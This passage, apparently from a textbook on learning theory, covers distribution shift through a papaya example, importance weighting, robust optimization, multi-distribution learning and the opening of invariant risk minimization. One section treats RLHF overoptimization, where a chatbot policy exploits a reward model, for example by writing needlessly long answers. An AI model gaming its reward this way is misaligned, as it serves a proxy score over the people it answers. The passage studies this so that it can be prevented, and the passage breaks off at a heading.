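Suppose the neighbouring island differs only in that an extra 10% of its papayas have spoiled, all with a softness of 7 or more. Tasty papayas in that band then make up 13% of the island's papayas instead of 23%, and bad ones make up 17% instead of 7%.

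| Rule | Empirical risk | True risk, first island | True risk, second island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Rule 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Rule 7 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The gap for rule 5 is now exactly 0.13. But rule 5, which ERM returns, is still only 0.04 worse than rule 4, because the spoiled fruit raises the risk of all three rules by the same amount. The shift increases ERM's excess risk only when it affects some rules more than others. If L_D'(h) - L_D(h) lies between a and b for every rule, the excess risk under D' is at most 2 epsilon + (b - a).

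In the worst case b - a is 2d, and the excess can reach 0.26. The earlier pair of rules have true risks of 0.20 and 0.26 and tie at 0.23 on the sample. If only the better rule is wrong on 10% of the first island's papayas, and the second island instead has papayas on which only the worse rule is wrong, the true risks on the second island are 0.10 and 0.36.

### Estimating the gap without labels

The newcomer can inspect papayas on the second island without tasting them, and would like to estimate d from those inspections. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that finite samples don't give accurate estimates of total variation for arbitrary distributions. If the newcomer measures softness very finely, two samples from the same island will have no values in common, so they will look as different as two samples can. The paper also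 points out that total variation is too strict, because it includes events that have nothing to do with the rules' mistakes.

They use the disagreements between rules instead. Whether two rules disagree about a papaya depends only on its softness, so the newcomer can count disagreements without tasting anything. The discrepancy between D and D' is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between the probability that the two rules disagree under D and under D'. (The divergence that Ben-David and colleagues define is twice this number.)

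Suppose a third island is like the first, except that 10% of all its papayas have a softness of 7 or more instead of below 4. Papayas of any given softness are still as likely to be tasty as on the first island. The total variation distance between the two islands' distributions is 0.1. But the discrepancy is 0, because the three rules disagree only about papayas between 4 and 7, which are as common as before. The true risks of all three rules rise by only 0.007, because the rules are wrong about 23% of papayas with a softness of 7 or more and 17% of those below 4.

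To turn a discrepancy into a bound on the risk, let h* be the rule in H with the smallest total of L_D(h*) + L_D'(h*), and call this total lambda. If a rule h is wrong about a papaya, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. Therefore

Under the 0-1 loss, the loss of a hypothesis h on a new distribution D' can be bounded using its loss on the original distribution D. For a fixed hypothesis h* in the same class,

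L_D'(h) ≤ L_D'(h*) + P_D'(h and h* disagree)
≤ L_D'(h*) + P_D(h and h* disagree) + discrepancy
≤ L_D'(h*) + L_D(h) + L_D(h*) + discrepancy
= L_D(h) + discrepancy + lambda,

where the discrepancy is the largest difference, over pairs of hypotheses in the class, between their probabilities of disagreeing under D and under D', and lambda = L_D(h*) + L_D'(h*).

The third line holds because two rules that disagree can't both be right.

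The learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled samples if the VC dimension is finite. With 10,000 unlabelled papayas from each island, threshold rules and delta = 0.05, the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues adds a margin of 0.19 to the estimate. They compute the estimate by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the best classifier built from the disagreement regions misclassifies 45% of the papayas from each island, the estimated discrepancy is 1 - 0.45 - 0.45 = 0.10. Finding the best classifier is intractable for most classes, so in practice they use an approximate one.

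Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to other losses by measuring the loss of one rule's predictions against another's. This covers regression, where two rules nearly always disagree a little. Their bound on L_D'(h) also avoids counting the best rule's error twice. It is the sum of

- the true risk under D' of the best rule for D',
- the expected loss, under D, between h and the best rule for D,
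- the discrepancy, and
- the expected loss, under D, between the best rule for D and the best rule for D'.

With no shift, this bound gives 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 for the true risk of rule 5, and the bound with lambda gives 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64. The true risk is 0.24. Neither bound is always smaller than the other.

### When the labels follow a new rule

No method based on unlabelled data can detect a change in the answers alone. The island with the spoiled fruit has the same softness scores as the first, so the discrepancy is 0, but every true risk is 0.10 higher. If the second island instead grew a variety for which all the answers were reversed, the softness scores could still be identical, but rule 5 would be wrong about 76% of the papayas.

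The terms in the bounds that involve the best rule for D' account for this. With reversed answers, the risks of each rule on the two islands add up to 1, so lambda = 1 and the bound correctly guarantees nothing. But the learner can't calculate lambda without labels from D'. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well on both distributions. Narrower versions of the discrepancy give sharper bounds, but *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that learners can't estimate these versions in the standard setting.

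The simplest solution is often to taste some fruit from the second island. By the finite-class formula, 240 labelled papayas are enough to estimate the loss of all three rules there to within 0.1, with delta = 0.05.

### Reweighting the examples

If the learner knows how D' differs from D, it can correct for the difference. The importance weight of an example is w(z) = D'(z) / D(z), its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. Multiplying each loss by its weight gives

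E_D[ w(z) l(h, z) ] = sum over z of D(z) × (D'(z) / D(z)) × l(h, z) = L_D'(h).

So the true risk under D' equals the true risk under D for a new loss, w(z) l(h, z), and the results about changing the loss apply. In particular, a set that is representative for the old loss may not be representative for the weighted one.

The method needs D to produce every kind of example that D' does. If the second island has green papayas and the first has none, no weight can make up for the missing data.

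On the third island, which has more very soft papayas, the weights are 40/30 = 1.33 for the softest band, 26/36 = 0.72 for the firmest and 1 for the others. The newcomer can estimate them from softness alone, because taste depends on softness in the same way on both islands. Statisticians call this covariate shift. On the island with the spoiled fruit, weights based on softness are all 1, so they change nothing. The newcomer has to taste papayas to find the correct weights, which are 17/7 = 2.43 for a bad papaya in the softest band and 13/23 = 0.57 for a tasty one.

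Weighting can be unnecessary even under covariate shift. Rule 4 predicts the more common taste in every softness band, so it is the best of the three rules for any mix of softness. Given enough data from the first island, ERM without weights will find it. Weights help when each rule in the class is good for some inputs and bad for others, so that the best rule depends on the mix.

### What the weights cost

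If the weights go up to M, the weighted loss lies between 0 and M, and the sample size given by Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of M². For 1,000 rules, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, weights up to 10 raise the sample size from 2,442 to about 244,000.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, obtained a sharper bound that uses the second moment of the weights, V = E_D[w²]. They apply Bernstein's inequality, since the variance of the weighted loss is at most V. For a finite class, and covering errors in both directions, the margin is

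2M ln(2|H|/delta) / (3m) + sqrt( 2V ln(2|H|/delta) / m ).

The average weight is always 1 and w² is at most Mw, so V is at most M. The square root therefore grows at most like sqrt(M), whereas the Hoeffding margin grows like M. For M = 10, the worst case is V = 10, which occurs when D' covers only a tenth of D and the other examples have weight 0. About 101,000 examples are then enough. V is often much smaller. Suppose a rare variety makes up 1 in 82 papayas on the first island and 10 in 82 on the second, and the islands are otherwise alike. The rare papayas have a weight of 10 and the others 0.89, so V = 2 and about 22,700 examples are enough.

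A better proof could not remove the dependence on the second moment. Cortes and colleagues showed that if the class contains a rule that is wrong on every example and m is at least M²/(V - 1), then the largest gap is at least sqrt((V - 1) / (4m)) with some fixed positive probability.

Often the weights have no upper limit. Suppose the training inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the target inputs follow a bell curve with the same centre and standard deviation 10. The training sample will contain only a few points far from the centre, and they will have enormous weights. The weight of the most extreme point grows like m^0.99, almost as fast as the sample size m, so a few points determine which rule is chosen.

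Cortes and colleagues tested a similar problem with mixtures of two bell curves. When the training curves were 0.3 times as wide as the target curves, the error after 5,000 examples was still close to 50%, about the same as guessing. When they were 0.75 times as wide, learning succeeded fairly quickly. The weights are unbounded in both cases, but their second moment is finite only when the ratio of widths is above about 0.71. For unbounded weights with a finite second moment, they proved a guarantee whose margin shrinks like m^(-3/8), slightly more slowly than the usual m^(-1/2). They found that capping the weights, a common remedy, doesn't always help.

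### Worst-case weights

When a learner expects a shift but doesn't know which one, it can use distributionally robust optimization, which chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case risk over all distributions close to D. One definition of "close" allows every D' whose weights are at most M, so that no kind of example is more than M times as common under D' as under D.

The worst such distribution puts weight M on the examples with the highest losses, until these make up a fraction 1/M of D, and weight 0 on all the others. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over the worst-off fraction 1/M, which is the conditional value at risk with alpha = 1/M. To write it as an ordinary expected loss, take any number t. Since the weights average 1 and are at most M,

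E_D[w l] = t + E_D[ w (l - t) ] ≤ t + M E_D[ max(l - t, 0) ].

The two sides are equal for the worst weights when t is the loss that separates the worst-off fraction from the rest. So the robust learner is again doing ERM with a changed loss, t + M max(l - t, 0), and minimizes over t as well as over the rules.

Every worst-case risk is accurate to within epsilon if the earlier condition on every threshold of the loss holds with a tolerance of epsilon/M. With M = 10 and the same settings as before, this takes about 244,000 examples, as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single known set of weights up to 10.

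For the 0-1 loss, though, this kind of robustness achieves little. A rule with true risk p has a worst-case risk of min(Mp, 1). With M = 2 the three papaya rules have worst-case risks of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.80, in the same order as their true risks. With M = 10 all three worst-case risks are 1, so the learner can't use them to choose a rule.

The order can change when the loss takes more than two values. Suppose one rule has a loss of 0.3 on every example, and another has a loss of 1 on 20% of examples and 0 on the rest. The second has the lower average, 0.20, but with M = 2 its worst-case risk is 0.40, against 0.30 for the first. Robust methods can also restrict the weights, for instance by assigning one weight to each of several data sources.

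### Shifts that the learner causes

In all of these cases D' is the same whichever rule the learner picks, but sometimes the choice itself changes the distribution. Suppose a fruit seller announces that the stall buys papayas by rule 5, and growers respond by softening half of their bad, firm papayas to a softness of 5. The softened papayas make up 15% of the island's fruit, so the true risk of rule 5 rises from 0.24 to 0.39. The seller's sample can't reflect this, because it was drawn before the growers heard of the rule.

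The same problem arises when developers train chatbots with human feedback. They use people's ratings or comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. They then adjust the chatbot's policy, its way of choosing a response to each prompt, to increase the predicted reward. The adjusted policy produces different responses from those that people judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a counterpart of covariate shift and gives the example of a policy that learns to write needlessly long answers because the reward model scores them highly.

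Regret measures how far a policy's true expected reward falls short of the best policy's. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a small prediction error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee small regret. They study reward models that are linear in known features of the response, fitted to comparisons by maximum likelihood. The fitted model's error, measured along the directions that the data cover, shrinks at a rate of 1/sqrt(n) with n comparisons. But they construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that always picks the highest predicted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

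A simpler example with ratings shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. People always rate A at 0.9. They rate B at 1 half of the time and at 0 otherwise, so its true reward is 0.5. Each of the n ratings is of B with probability 1/n. With probability at least 0.36, exactly one rating is of B, and half of the time that rating is 1. In that case, the reward model, which averages each response's ratings, predicts 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

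On the training distribution, this model has a mean squared error of 0.25/n, which is 0.00025 for 1,000 ratings. But the policy that picks the highest prediction always picks B and loses 0.4. Its expected regret is at least 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.072, however large n is.

The training distribution in this example changes with n. For any fixed distribution that includes B, enough ratings would reveal B's true reward. No single sample size makes the regret small for every distribution, although uniform convergence gives one that works for the prediction error.

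### When a guarantee returns

The regret is small if the optimized policy stays close enough to the training data. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. Let e be the true reward of a response minus its predicted reward, and let sigma be the standard deviation of e under the training distribution. A policy pi gives each response an importance weight w relative to that distribution. Suppose that the weights have a variance of at most C, both for pi and for a second policy pi' with weights w'. Write e_0 for the average of e. Then the average error under pi minus the average error under pi' is

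E[ (w - w')(e - e_0) ] ≤ 2 sigma sqrt(C),

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, where E is the average over the training distribution. Subtracting e_0 changes nothing, because both sets of weights average 1. A reward model that is too generous by the same amount everywhere therefore does no harm, just as the spoiled fruit didn't affect the choice between the papaya rules.

Among policies with a weight variance of at most C, let pi have the highest true reward and pi' the highest predicted reward. The regret of pi' relative to pi is at most 2 sigma sqrt(C). With sigma = 0.05, this bound is 0.10 for C = 1 and 1 for C = 100. The second bound is trivial if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The variance C is V - 1, which also determines how many extra samples importance weighting needs.

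*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows which responses the data need to cover. If a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, and that response makes up a fraction p of the training responses to the prompt, the second moment of the policy's weights is 1/p. The coverage coefficient C(pi) is the average of 1/p over prompts. Gamma is the root mean square prediction error after subtracting each prompt's average error, which doesn't affect the choice of response.

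The policy that picks the response with the highest predicted reward has regret at most 2 gamma sqrt(K - 1), where K is the coverage coefficient for the rarest response that any reward model in the class could rank first. With gamma = 0.02, K = 2 gives a bound of 0.04. But if the class could rank first a response that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training responses to each prompt, the bound is about 4. For this policy, the training data must therefore include the bad responses that the model might mistake for good ones, as well as many good responses.

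A pessimistic policy avoids that requirement. It maximizes

predicted reward of pi - gamma sqrt(C(pi) - 1),

where the second term is the largest possible error in the predicted reward of pi. The true reward of the chosen policy is therefore at least its penalized score. That score is at least the penalized score of the best policy pi*, which is at least the true reward of pi* minus 2 gamma sqrt(C(pi*) - 1). So the regret depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. In the example with 1,000 ratings, the penalty lowers the score of B from 1 to 0.50 and that of A by only 0.0005, so the pessimistic policy picks A.

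Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast. On their problem with four responses, the regret of a pessimistic version of maximum likelihood shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), and they proved that no method can beat this rate in general. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) also requires the data to cover only the target policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee in terms of a coverage coefficient, and also assumes that the class of reward models contains the true reward.

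Pessimism has practical drawbacks. Lee and colleagues point out that the learner has to know gamma and the probabilities with which the training responses arose. If no model in the class matches the true rewards, bounding gamma may also require guessing the size of the mismatch. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm can't always be applied directly to neural networks. They see their result as justifying the common practice of penalizing the policy for moving far from the original one.

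Developers can also stop optimizing early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as a policy optimizes an imperfect substitute. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two reward functions, treated as vectors, the learner can stop before the reward starts to fall under any function within that angle of the substitute. This cautious rule often gives up some true reward, because the reward would still be rising under most of those functions.

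All of these guarantees need some information about the true reward. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a choice between two actions in two possible worlds. The true success rates differ between the worlds, but the predicted reward is 1/2 for both actions in both worlds. A learner that sees only the predictions behaves identically in both worlds, however many predictions it sees, so it has to check some real outcomes. Developers can do this by collecting new ratings of the optimized policy's responses, which adds those responses to the training distribution. Each further round of optimization can move the policy away from the rated responses again.

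## Mixing several environments

Many training sets combine data from more than one distribution. Developers may add ratings of an updated chatbot's responses to their older ratings, medical records may come from several hospitals, and a fruit seller may buy papayas from ten islands. Each source is an environment e with its own distribution D_e.

The environment mixture D_pi is the distribution that first draws an environment, choosing e with probability pi_e, and then draws an example from D_e. With k environments, the true risk of a rule under the mixture is the weighted average of its risks in the environments:

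L_Dpi(h) = pi_1 L_D1(h) + ... + pi_k L_Dk(h).

### Two ways to sample a mixture

The learner can follow the definition and pick an environment at random for each example. This works even if the learner knows nothing about the distributions D_e, as long as it can draw from each of them. The examples are independent draws from D_pi, so all the earlier sample sizes apply. For 1,000 rules, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, 2,442 examples are enough.

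Alternatively, the learner can fix the counts in advance and take, say, 244 papayas from each of ten islands. These examples are still independent, but they no longer share one distribution, and the usual statements of the theorems assume that they do.

An exercise in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David deals with this for rules that make no mistakes on the sample. Let example i come from its own distribution D_i, and let D̄ be the average of the m distributions. Suppose a rule has risk p_i under D_i, and its risk under D̄, which is the average of the p_i, is above epsilon. The chance that the rule gets every example right is (1 - p_1) × ... × (1 - p_m). A product of m nonnegative numbers is at most the m-th power of their average, so this chance is at most (1 - epsilon)^m. This is the same bound as for identical distributions, so the rest of the earlier argument still applies.

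Epsilon-representativeness carries over too, because the proof of Hoeffding's inequality needs only independence. The proof bounds a separate factor for each example, whatever that example's expected loss, and multiplies the bounds. As usual, the probability that L_S(h) is more than epsilon away from the average of the expected losses, which is the true risk under D̄, is at most 2 exp(-2 m epsilon²). If the counts are proportional to the weights pi_e, D̄ is the mixture, and 2,442 examples are again enough.

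Fixed counts are slightly more accurate because the number of examples from each environment doesn't vary by chance. If a rule has a risk of 0.1 on one island and 0.5 on another, its average loss on 100 papayas has a standard deviation of 0.046 when a coin toss picks the island for each papaya, and 0.041 when 50 papayas come from each island.

If the counts m_e don't match the weights, the learner can average the losses within each environment and combine the averages with the weights pi_e. Hoeffding's inequality then holds with m replaced by

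1 / ( pi_1² / m_1 + ... + pi_k² / m_k ).

If the two islands get equal weight, 900 papayas from one and 100 from the other count only as much as 360 split evenly between them. Weighting the islands equally is importance weighting again, with a weight of 0.56 for each papaya from the first island and 5 for each from the second.

### From each environment to the mixture, but not back

Write S_e for the examples from environment e. If every S_e is epsilon-representative for its own D_e, the weighted average of the empirical risks is within epsilon of the mixture risk for every rule h:

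| sum of pi_e L_Se(h) - sum of pi_e L_De(h) | ≤ sum of pi_e | L_Se(h) - L_De(h) | ≤ epsilon.

The argument involves no probability, so it holds for all weights at once, including weights the learner chooses after seeing the data. For example, a fruit seller who doesn't yet know how much fruit will come from each island can choose the weights later.

A pooled set can be ε-representative for the mixture even when its parts are not ε-representative for their own environments. Suppose a rule has a true risk of 0.3 on each of two equally weighted islands. The seller tastes 100 papayas from each, and the rule is wrong about 50 from the first island and 10 from the second. Its empirical risks are 0.5 and 0.1. The deviations of +0.2 and -0.2 cancel, so the pooled empirical risk is 60/200 = 0.3. For the class containing only this rule, the pooled set is 0-representative for the mixture, while each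 half is only 0.2-representative for its island.

Such an error matters when the seller cares about the islands separately. Suppose a second rule has a risk of 0.45 on each island, and the sample estimate is exact. A seller who wants the smallest risk on the worse island compares the first rule's 0.5 with the second rule's 0.45 and picks the second, although the first rule's true figure is 0.3.

Deviations this large are rare for a single fixed rule and 100 papayas, but with many rules they can occur in a sample sized for the mixture. If 2,442 examples come evenly from ten environments, each supplies about 244. For 1,000 rules and delta = 0.01, the finite-class formula then guarantees that the pooled set is 0.05-representative, but only that every environment's sample is 0.17-representative.

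### What a guarantee for every environment costs

To make all ten samples 0.05-representative, the learner can split the failure probability and allow 0.001 for each environment. With 1,000 rules, each environment then needs 2,902 examples, for a total of 29,020, against 2,442 for the mixture. Nearly all of the increase comes from needing ten separate samples, because splitting the failure probability makes each sample only 19% larger.

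When some environments are rare, random sampling from the mixture takes more draws to collect enough examples from each one. If an environment has a weight of 1%, the learner needs about 290,000 draws to collect 2,902 examples from it. A sample of 2,442 draws will contain about 24 of them. The mixture guarantee barely limits a rule's error in such an environment, since being wrong on every example from it adds only 0.01 to the rule's mixture risk.

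### The worst environment

Multi-distribution learning seeks a rule whose risk is low in every environment. The learner measures a rule h by its worst-environment risk, the largest of L_D1(h), ..., L_Dk(h), and tries to come within epsilon of the smallest such risk that any rule in H achieves. Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab, Ariel Procaccia and Mingda Qiao introduced the problem in 2017 as collaborative learning. It arises when hospitals want one diagnostic model that works for all of them, or when developers want a model to serve every group of its users.

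The best rule for the mixture may be a poor choice when the goal is to minimize the maximum risk across environments. Suppose two environments have equal weight, and rule A has risks of 0.05 and 0.45 in them, while rule B has risks of 0.30 and 0.28. Rule A has the lower average risk (0.25 against 0.29), but rule B has the lower maximum (0.30 against 0.45).

One solution is to make the sample from each of the k environments (epsilon/2)-representative and choose the rule whose largest empirical risk across environments is smallest. The ERM lemma still applies, because the largest of k numbers moves by at most epsilon/2 if each of them does. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, describe this approach and note that it needs k times as many samples as learning from one distribution. For a class of VC dimension d, that is of order dk/epsilon²,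 ignoring logarithmic factors.

Adaptive sampling, in which the learner decides where to draw next after seeing earlier results, needs far fewer examples. It takes advantage of the fact that a richer class requires more examples to find a good rule but not to check one. Checking a finished rule in ten environments to within 0.05, with delta = 0.01, takes 1,521 examples from each.

### When some rule is perfect everywhere

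In the simplest case, some rule in H makes no mistakes in any environment. The 2017 method keeps a list of environments that still lack a good rule. The constants below are those that *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) uses for a more general version. Each round goes as follows.

1. Draw examples from the equal mixture of the listed environments and run ERM. With order d/epsilon examples, the resulting rule very probably has an average risk of at most epsilon/16 over the list.
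2. At most half of the listed environments can then have a risk above epsilon/8, or the average would be higher than epsilon/16.
3. Test the rule on order 1/epsilon new examples from each listed environment, and cross off those where its observed error is at most epsilon/2. With high probability, every environment with a risk of at most epsilon/8 passes and none with a risk above epsilon does.

The list shrinks by at least half each round, so about log2 k rounds are enough. The learner draws d/epsilon examples once per round instead of once per environment, and runs at most k + k/2 + k/4 + ... < 2k tests. The total is of order (d + k)/epsilon up to logarithms, compared with dk/epsilon without adaptive sampling.

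This method leaves each environment with its own rule. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) get a single predictor by keeping all the environments, raising the weight of those where the latest rule did badly, and taking a majority vote of the rules at the end. Suppose that in some environment at least three quarters of the rules are good, meaning that their risk is at most tau. The vote is wrong only if at least half of all the rules are wrong. At most a quarter are not good, so at least a quarter of all the rules must be good rules making a mistake. If exactly three quarters are good, the expected fraction of all the rules that are good but make a mistake is at most (3/4) tau, so by Markov's inequality the vote is wrong with probability at most 3 tau. A larger share of good rules only improves the bound.

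Haghtalab and colleagues also worked out how many rounds of sampling the savings require. With r rounds, the learner needs order (k^(2/r) d + k)/epsilon examples, up to logarithms, and they proved that some factor of the form k^(c/r) is unavoidable. An example in the style of their proof shows why. Suppose one of 100 environments takes 10,000 examples to learn, ten take 1,000 each, and the other 89 take 100 each. Examples from one environment don't help with the others, and the learner can't tell a hard environment from an easier one without drawing about as many examples as it takes to learn the easier one.

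- In one round, the learner has to draw 10,000 examples from every environment, a million in all.
- In two rounds, it can draw 1,000 from each and then 10,000 from the one that remains, which takes 110,000.
- In three rounds, it can draw 100 from each, 1,000 from each of the eleven that remain, and 10,000 from the last, which takes 31,000.

### When no rule is perfect

If every rule makes some mistakes, the learner can't recognise a good rule by its low error, because it doesn't know how low the error can go. The algorithms for this case treat learning as a game between a learner, who picks rules, and an adversary, who picks weights for the environments. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, start with equal weights and repeat three steps:

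1. Find the rule h_t with the smallest weighted empirical risk under the current weights.
2. Estimate the risk of h_t in each environment from new examples.
3. Multiply each environment's weight by exp(eta × estimated risk), where eta is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

After T rounds, the output is a randomized predictor that picks one of h_1, ..., h_T at random for each prediction. Let OPT be the smallest worst-environment risk in H. The rule that achieves OPT has a mixture risk of at most OPT under any weights, so the mixture risk of h_t under the weights of round t is at most OPT plus a small error. The update in step 3 is known as Hedge. By a standard guarantee, with losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable eta, the average risk of h_1, ..., h_T in any one environment exceeds their average risk under the changing weights by at most sqrt(ln k / (2T)).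 The randomized predictor's risk in every environment is therefore at most OPT plus the small error and this Hedge term. For ten environments, 461 rounds reduce the Hedge term to 0.05.

The difficulty is to avoid drawing new data in every round. An earlier algorithm drew new data each time and needed order d/epsilon⁴ + k/epsilon² examples. Zhang and colleagues reuse one growing collection for step 1. They show that this collection gives accurate weighted risks, for all rules and all weights at once, if it contains at least w_e × N examples from each environment e, where w_e is the environment's current weight and N is of order (d + k)/epsilon². The k in N accounts for covering all possible weights.

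The number of samples the collection needs from each environment is therefore N times the highest weight that environment has had. If every environment had nearly all the weight at some point, the total would be about kN and the method would save nothing. But Hedge changes the weights slowly. An environment takes order 1/epsilon² rounds to go from a weight of 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight environments can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time. Since T is of order ln(k)/epsilon², only about ln k environments ever reach 1/4. A more careful argument covers the smaller weights and shows that the highest weights add up to no more than a power of a logarithm.

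The resulting rate, (d + k)/epsilon², matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the rates with and without adaptive sampling, and their values for d = k = 100 and epsilon = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Same number from every environment | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule is perfect everywhere | dk/epsilon = 200,000 | (d + k)/epsilon = 4,000 |
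| No rule is perfect | dk/epsilon² = 4,000,000 | (d + k)/epsilon² = 80,000 |

Zhang and Zhou proved a sample-size bound of order (d + k)(OPT + epsilon)/epsilon², which connects the two rows. If OPT, the worst-environment risk of the best rule, is 0.05, the bound gives 8,000 examples.

The sample size N that Zhang and colleagues specify has large constants. With d = k = 10, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, it is more than three trillion examples.

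The adaptive sample isn't epsilon-representative for every environment. An environment that never gets much weight supplies too few examples to judge every rule in H there. The learner only needs enough data to judge each environment in proportion to its weight and to check the rules it picks.

### One rule or a random choice of rules

When there are several environments, choosing a rule at random can give a lower worst-case risk than any single rule. This can't happen with one distribution, because the risk of a random choice is then an average of the rules' risks, which is at least as large as the smallest of them. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k inputs and k rules. Environment i always produces input i, and rule i is wrong only on that input. A rule chosen uniformly at random has a risk of 1/k in every environment,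 but each rule on its own is always wrong in one of them.

A patient might reasonably object to a diagnosis that depends on a random draw, so a fixed predictor would be useful. Zhang and colleagues proved that a learner that must return a single rule from H needs on the order of dk/epsilon² examples in the worst case, which cancels the benefit of adaptive sampling. In the example, a majority vote of three or more of the rules is right everywhere, but the vote isn't one of the rules.

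Larsen and colleagues showed that going outside H doesn't solve the problem in general, because finding a good fixed predictor can be computationally intractable even when ERM is easy and the learner knows all the distributions. In their construction, the environments come in pairs. Both members of a pair produce the same inputs, but one labels them all "yes" and the other labels them all "no". A coin toss has a risk of 1/2 in every environment, and a fixed predictor matches this only if it answers "yes" to exactly half of the inputs in every pair. Finding answers that balance many overlapping groups of inputs is a known hard problem. Under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithms, no efficient algorithm can even come close in general.

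The construction depends on environments that disagree about the labels of the same inputs. If each input has the same label probabilities in every environment and the set of inputs is finite, Larsen and colleagues can turn any randomized predictor into a fixed one. They draw extra examples from each environment. Where an input's labels clearly lean one way, the new predictor gives the majority label. For every other input, it picks one of the randomized predictor's rules at random and always uses that rule's answer for that input. These inputs are each too rare or too evenly balanced to matter much, so their errors average out in every environment at once. This takes on the order of k/epsilon² extra examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is no more than the randomized learner already uses.

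The obstacle also disappears when the environments are overlapping groups within one population, such as patients over 60 and patients at one clinic. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that each input then has only one label distribution. For this setting, Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, obtained a fixed predictor with the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, provided that a computer can order the inputs. Larsen and colleagues left open whether a fixed predictor needs more examples in the general problem when computing time is unlimited.

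### Noisy labels

In a case between the two extremes in the table, one rule in H is the best possible predictor in every environment, but each label is wrong with some probability below 1/2. For a single distribution and a constant noise rate, ERM needs only order d/epsilon examples, as it does without noise. One might expect (d + k)/epsilon for k environments.

Hanashiro and colleagues proved in February 2026 that this is impossible, even if the learner may return a different rule for each environment. With a noise rate of 1/4, every learner needs at least order

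d/epsilon + k × min( 1/epsilon², d/epsilon )

examples, and a version of the method that crosses environments off a list achieves this up to logarithms when the learner knows the noise rate.

The tests require the extra examples. Without noise, a good rule makes almost no mistakes, and order 1/epsilon examples are enough to check this. With noise, the learner has to distinguish an error rate of 0.25 from one of 0.25 + epsilon, which takes order 1/epsilon² examples. It could instead learn a nearly perfect rule for that environment and compare the two rules on the same examples. The comparison takes few examples, because noise matters only where the rules disagree, but learning the reference rule takes order d/epsilon. Hanashiro and colleagues showed that no test needs fewer examples than both options, and that a learner can't skip the tests, since one environment in an unknown position may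 be the only one where a rule fails.

For d = 1,000, k = 100 and epsilon = 0.01, the rate is 110,000 without noise and 1.1 million with it, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Learning each environment separately would take 10 million. But if d is below 1/epsilon, which is 100 here, sharing data between environments does not improve the rate over learning them separately.

These figures apply when the learner is compared with a known noise rate. If the noise varies and the learner has to come within epsilon of the lowest possible error in each environment, without knowing that error, the lower bound gains a term of k sqrt(d)/epsilon. This term exceeds the number of samples needed for testing once d is larger than 1/epsilon².

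### Environments that nobody sampled

The guarantees in this section cover an environment that supplied no examples only if its distribution is a mixture of the sampled ones. If every sampled environment has an epsilon-representative set, the bound holds for all mixture weights, so it covers a new island that grows the same fruit in different proportions. For any other distribution, the triangle bound adds the distance to the nearest such mixture, and the learner can't measure that distance without data from the new environment. In the construction that Haghtalab and colleagues use for their lower bound, a learner that knows 99 environments completely still has to guess about the labels in the hundredth.

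Sampling the environments at random gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a company picks ten hospitals at random from a large population and measures one fixed rule's risk in each of them exactly. Each hospital counts as one example, so the sample size is 10. With delta = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the rule's average risk over the whole population within 0.43 of its average over the ten, however many patients each hospital contributes. Getting within 0.05 would take 738 hospitals. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the population average, and the rule could still do badly at the next hospital to adopt it.

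## A worked case: invariant risk minimization

Guarantees for a mixture give little protection in an environment that supplied no data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to address this by comparing the training environments. A pattern that holds equally well in all of them may also hold in a new one, but a pattern whose strength varies may not. A standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so it learns to recognise the background and then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

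IRM measures instability with a penalty that isn't an average loss, so the definition of an epsilon-representative set doesn't directly apply to it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the definition apply by changing the domain, the loss and the distribution.

### The invariance penalty

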